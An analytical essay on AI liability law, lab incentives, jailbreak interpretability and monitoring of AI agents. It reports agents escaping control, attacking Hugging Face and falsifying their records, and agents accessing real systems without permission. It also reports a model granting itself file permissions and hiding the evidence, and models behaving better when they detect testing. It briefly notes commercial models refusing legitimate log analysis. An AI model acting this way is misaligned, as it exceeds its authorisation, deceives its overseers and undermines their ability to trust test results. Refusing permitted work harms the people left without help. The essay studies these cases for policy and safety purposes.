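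ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The new rules won't help those customers, who are in much the same position as the British cardholders Anderson described, or a user whose assistant was tricked into paying a false invoice.

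A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI company was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such a law, partly because it is unclear who is liable for harm that a system causes during testing, before anyone sells it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided. One Green member objected to excusing harm as innovation, comparing it to a phone charger exploding in someone's house.

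### Who presses AI labs, and about what

Business customers have good reason to press labs about prompt injection, because it harms them directly. A company whose AI assistant leaks its contracts can complain or switch to another lab, and replacing a model is usually easier than moving a company's email. Microsoft faced a similar threat of losing customers over its web server.

Customers have much less reason to care about jailbreaks, because the worst effects fall on other people. They mostly notice safeguards when one blocks their own work. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack logs with leading commercial models. *Policy Pulse* reports that every model they tried refused, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. A lab that loses customers this way has a commercial reason to loosen its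 safeguards against misuse.

Buyers can learn more about a model's security than they could about Windows 2000's, since labs publish test results. But labs choose and pay many of their outside testers, as vendors did under the Common Criteria. Tests by government institutes such as AISI are closer to Orange Book evaluations, because the institutes don't depend on labs for income.

Governments have supplied most of the pressure over misuse. The export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly government pressure can work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the controls led Anthropic to open its reporting program for cybersecurity jailbreaks. But officials had published no standard that Anthropic could have designed the model to meet. An executive order has since required agencies to set a threshold for "covered frontier models" based on cyber capability. The framework was due on August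 1 but is classified, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently.

Two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make the largest developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. A company without that ability could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The bill would do more to limit the damage from a failure than to prevent one. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which had checked Anthropic's new safeguards in June, lost its third director in six months. The White House also left the center out of a new body for coordinating AI safety.

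A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. By February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The law was of limited use after the Hugging Face attack, which *Policy Pulse*, citing the broadcaster KQED, treats as a case the law missed.

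California sued OpenAI in November under much older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested dangerous models under strict control. It says the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. California's civil penalties for unfair competition are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the penalties.

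The case concerns OpenAI's own agents, but a similar argument could apply to jailbreaks or prompt injection. A lab that advertises strong safeguards while knowing of a universal jailbreak may be misleading its customers. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it hid ChatGPT's risks and suppressed internal warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), and Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information about the July attack. Private plaintiffs are testing whether a chatbot can be a defective product. In a case described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a plaintiff alleges negligence, a design defect and a failure to warn.

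The EU has gone furthest in telling labs how to organize themselves. Companies can sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do commit to assigning responsibility for severe risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities they must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which the review board found missing at Microsoft. Culture is much harder for regulators to inspect than an organization chart or a budget.

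### Whether liability makes labs look away

Liability may discourage a lab from finding out about its own flaws. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the company knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence."

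The incentive can be written out. Let q₀ be the chance that a jailbreak leads to serious harm if the lab ignores a report of it, and q₁ the lower chance if the lab investigates and fixes it at a cost F. Let a₀ and a₁ be the chances that a court then makes the lab pay damages D. Ignoring the report is cheaper if

q₀ × a₀ × D < q₁ × a₁ × D + F

Suppose fixing a reported problem would cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, but acting on the report would leave a record that raises the lab's chance of losing in court over that harm from 20% to 60%. The lab's expected damages are then 0.4% of the full award if it ignores the report and 0.6% if it acts, so ignoring the report saves it money even if the fix is free.

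No-fault liability removes this problem because what the lab knew no longer matters. a₀ then equals a₁, so halving the chance of harm halves the expected damages. Anderson's cash machine example also supports no-fault liability, since American banks had to prove their case and so had good reason to keep good records. But the EU's new rules cover only some kinds of harm, and a victim still has to show that the model was defective, which may be difficult when every model can be jailbroken.

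Even under negligence law, ignoring a report is riskier than the example assumes. If someone hurt people with the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI, a court could treat his email as evidence that the company had been warned, which would raise a₀. California's complaint similarly treats the signs that OpenAI allegedly missed as evidence against the company. A lab is better protected if nobody sends it a report, which gives it a reason not to offer a reporting channel.

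Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to stay silent about flaws by penalizing companies that don't report them, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for software flaws that attackers are exploiting. They can also limit how courts use a company's records. American federal courts already don't accept repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. That rule doesn't cover reports received before the injury, but legislators could extend similar protection to labs that promptly fix a reported jailbreak.

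Limiting liability itself would be a blunter solution. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, and its spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". A lab with such protection would face less legal risk from reading a jailbreak report, but it would also have less incentive to fix the jailbreak.

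Liability of any kind works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a lab worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would lose no more than if it had caused $500 billion, and most of the damage would go uncompensated. Legal duties that apply before a release don't depend on whether the lab could pay for the damage.

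## Where a model differs from a program

A law can ban companies from selling products with known flaws only if people can agree on what counts as a flaw. They can agree for most software but often can't for a model's answers, and no review, bounty or disclosure rule removes this difficulty. Models also differ from programs in how they fail, how labs repair them and what they may do unprompted.

### No exact rule against helping with harm

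A specification defines what a program must do. A program that sorts a list must return the same items in order, and anyone can check the result without asking who wanted the list or why. Index Server broke an equally exact rule, which was never to write past the end of the buffer.

"Do not help with harm" has no such test, because the harm depends on what the user does with the answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model, in the same words, to find the weak points in the same piece of code, and one of them is a criminal. The model can't tell them apart. If an answer is worth b to each defender, and the criminal uses it to do damage h, answering does more good than harm when

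999 × b > h

One expert might think h is 100 times b, and another 10,000 times b. They could agree about every word of the model's answer and still disagree about whether a safeguard had failed. In a similar dispute over Fable 5, officials saw a serious jailbreak, while Moussouris saw the kind of request defenders make every day.

Much ordinary software also lacks a complete specification, but people could still tell that FaceTime shouldn't transmit sound from an unanswered call. Piao and colleagues describe a similar view of AI flaws, in which only the outcome matters. On this view, a command that leaks private data exposes a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection. Companies' reporting policies already tend to follow this approach, and only 45% of those that mentioned harmful output accepted reports of it.

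The outcome is enough to judge most cases of prompt injection, because the owner of the data can say that she didn't want it sent. It is enough for far fewer jailbreaks, because the user got what she asked for. People may also come to focus on whichever problems are easiest to define. Piao and colleagues found that vendors and academics mostly address technical vulnerabilities, while most public incidents involving AI concern harmful or misleading content.

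Microsoft has responded by making its security requirements for AI more flexible. It gives engineers examples of good practice and explains how each measure reduces risk, so teams can adapt the guidance to their own products. This approach is sensible for engineers, but an outside reviewer will find it harder to tell whether a team has complied.

### Looking for the cause inside a model

Apple's engineers could find and rewrite the faulty logic in FaceTime. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), contrasts this with AI models, whose behavior nobody can attribute to particular training data or weights. Interpretability researchers are trying to change that by studying the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer.

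Researchers have found some regularities in how jailbreaks work. *JailbreakLens* (2024) compared seven kinds of jailbreak on five models. The jailbreaks strengthened the internal components that favor agreeing and weakened those that favor refusing, so that a harmful request resembled a safe one inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how internal features influenced one another during one jailbreak of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model had begun a dangerous answer before it recognized the subject, and that its tendency to finish sentences grammatically then kept it going. In *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) followed up by studying a jailbreak that failed, but asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

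If researchers have found the cause of a jailbreak, removing it should stop the attack. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports some success with this test. The researchers identified a circuit, a set of connected components, that made up about 5% of a model's internal connections. They removed it while the model chose the first token of its answer, then restored it for the rest. The altered model began refusals instead of opening with "Sure".

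A smaller intervention failed in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 30 jailbreaks on Llama 2, an old open-weight model, and four worked. For each of the four, they switched off the three internal features they most suspected, and the jailbreak still worked every time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract that targeted interventions made the model more robust. They did find that jailbreaks that changed the paths by which features influenced one another were more likely to work (r = 0.46), but that correlation rests on only four successes. They suspect that jailbreaks work through many parts of a model at once, in which case no single component corresponds to a faulty line of code.

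Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, got further with one family of jailbreaks, in which the user asks the model to play a character. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity in each role. Then they calculated

assistant direction = average activity as the usual assistant − average activity across the roles

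This measures how far a model has drifted from its usual persona. Let a be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the model's internal state at some moment. The projection p = h · a falls as the model drifts. If p drops below a normal minimum τ, the researchers replace the state with

h + (τ − p) × a

which brings the projection back to exactly τ and leaves everything else alone. The correction reduced harmful replies, including replies to these jailbreaks, without making the models less capable. It is useful because it doesn't depend on recognizing a particular prompt. It also hints at an origin, since in the one model they could check, much the same direction existed before the developer trained it to be an assistant. They concluded that this later training only loosely ties a model to its persona. But the method applies only to jailbreaks that work by changing the persona.

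Engineers don't always need to know the cause of a problem to defend against it. Data execution prevention blocks attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet, and the latest version of Anthropic's classifiers reads a model's internal activity to detect jailbreaks without explaining them. But a lab that doesn't know the cause can't look for the same mistake elsewhere, as Microsoft's engineers were supposed to do when a flaw suggested wider problems in a subsystem. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to ask whether an agent's misbehavior comes from particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. At the pace Google was releasing models this autumn, several more could come out before the investigators finished.

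### Fixes that have to be taught again

Programmers can copy a repaired line of code into the next version of a program. But a lab that trains a new model from scratch gets new weights, so it has to train the old fixes into the model again from saved examples. The new model may not learn all the fixes equally well.

Few published tests follow the same fixes from one model to the next. In Timm and colleagues' tests, the Claude and GPT safeguards held up across versions. Grok's uneven record comes closest to showing a regression, but a count of working attacks can't show whether an old fix stopped working or never existed.

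The largest recent change between versions is in how an agent behaves in tests, rather than how well it resists jailbreaks. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulations, compared with about 80% for its predecessor. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. If they behave better because they can tell, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

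Software regresses too, which is why engineers rerun old tests, and labs have copied the practice. They can also keep a safety classifier when they replace the main model, because it is a separate system. But a rerun gives weaker assurance for a model than for a program. If n independent attempts at an old jailbreak all fail, the result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about

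3 / n

Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts for every old jailbreak on every new model. Software can easily run that many attempts, but they cover only the attacks the lab has saved.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A lab cannot patch or withdraw a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and most of the safeguards that labs rely on no longer apply to it. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use a classifier, and the lab cannot close the user's account or log the requests. Safeguards trained into the weights remain, but further training can usually remove them.

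Labs could try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model before publishing it, a method called unlearning. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the American AI policy advocacy group ARI, describes current methods as incomplete, vulnerable to attack and damaging to general performance. Leaving the knowledge out of training has worked better in small models, though not when the user supplies the missing facts.

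The best argument for publishing weights anyway is that defenders benefit too. Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack after commercial models had refused to help. Both Lu and colleagues and Wagle and colleagues needed access to the models' internal workings to run their experiments. How long a published model stays useful to attackers depends on the danger. One that can find flaws in 2026 software will become less useful as vendors fix those flaws, but one that can help someone make a pathogen may be just as dangerous ten years later.

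### When the model may be the attacker

An ordinary program does harm when its code contains a mistake or someone misuses it. An AI agent may also take a harmful step because it seems to help with the agent's task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, despite recognizing that this was outside their assigned tasks, and falsified parts of their records. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents, mostly running Claude Mythos 5, that targeted real people and organizations without permission during a cybersecurity test the same month.

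AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and allowed internet access, and it found no resulting real-world harm. The agents in both cases were also trying to complete tasks people had given them, so the incidents don't show that they had lasting aims of their own. Whether they did may not matter much to a security engineer, because an agent that keeps looking for a way around a rule is closer to an intruder than to a program with a bug.

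Test results are harder to trust for a model than for a program. An unchecked buffer can overflow whether or not the program is being tested. Volkswagen's cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road, but only because people had designed the software to detect a test. A model may learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They found that the model often had no valid grounds for that conclusion.

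Interpretability can help here. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file, removed the evidence and described the removal as harmless tidying. Researchers found that internal features associated with concealment were active at the time, which gave them a warning sign even though they couldn't trace it to a cause in training.

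Nadella proposes treating every model as an insider risk, companies' term for employees who could do damage with the access their jobs give them. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, so his proposal doesn't assume that models are malicious. Companies already deal with this by checking identities, limiting privileges and logging activity, and he wants them to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls would sit outside the model, every meaningful action would leave a record the model couldn't alter, and an authorized person could stop the model mid-task. He traces this approach to a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

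This answers much of the objection that a program has no aims. A rule that stops an assistant from emailing bank statements to a stranger works equally well whether the stranger prompted the email or the model decided to send it on its own. But 1,000 copies of one model may all make the same bad decision at once, which is less likely with 1,000 employees because their characters differ. The copies can also search for a gap in the controls for days without getting bored. Nadella explicitly sets aside the problem of giving models the right goals, and the more access a model needs to be useful, the less well containment can substitute for solving that problem.

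### What labs have that software vendors lacked

Some differences favor the labs. Log4Shell was in many companies' programs, and each company had to update its own. Only a few labs make the leading models, so when one fixes a model it hosts, it also protects the products other companies built on it.

Labs can also search their records for attacks they missed. In 2001 Microsoft could not search its customers' computers to find out whether anyone had exploited Index Server before the bulletin. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in records the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and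 had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so keeping records isn't enough without monitoring them. These were also Anthropic's internal records, and searching customers' conversations on that scale would be much more intrusive. Still, monitoring can catch behavior that pre-release tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behavior appeared only after that review, during monitored use.

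No staff could read 9.2 million records in a reasonable time, so labs depend on models to check other models. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Nadella recommends that models test one another, but warns that a company could end up with "nested black boxes", in which one model that nobody understands watches another.

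ARI gives a more hopeful calculation. If five safeguards each block 90% of attacks, and their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001%

The benefit of layering safeguards depends mostly on the assumption that they fail independently. If 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all five safeguards share, at least 1% get through, a thousand times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. Safeguards built on the same model are especially likely to share weaknesses. Nadella therefore wants companies to use a variety of models and never let a model verify its own work. But jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, and with so few leading labs, a company has few independent checkers to choose from.
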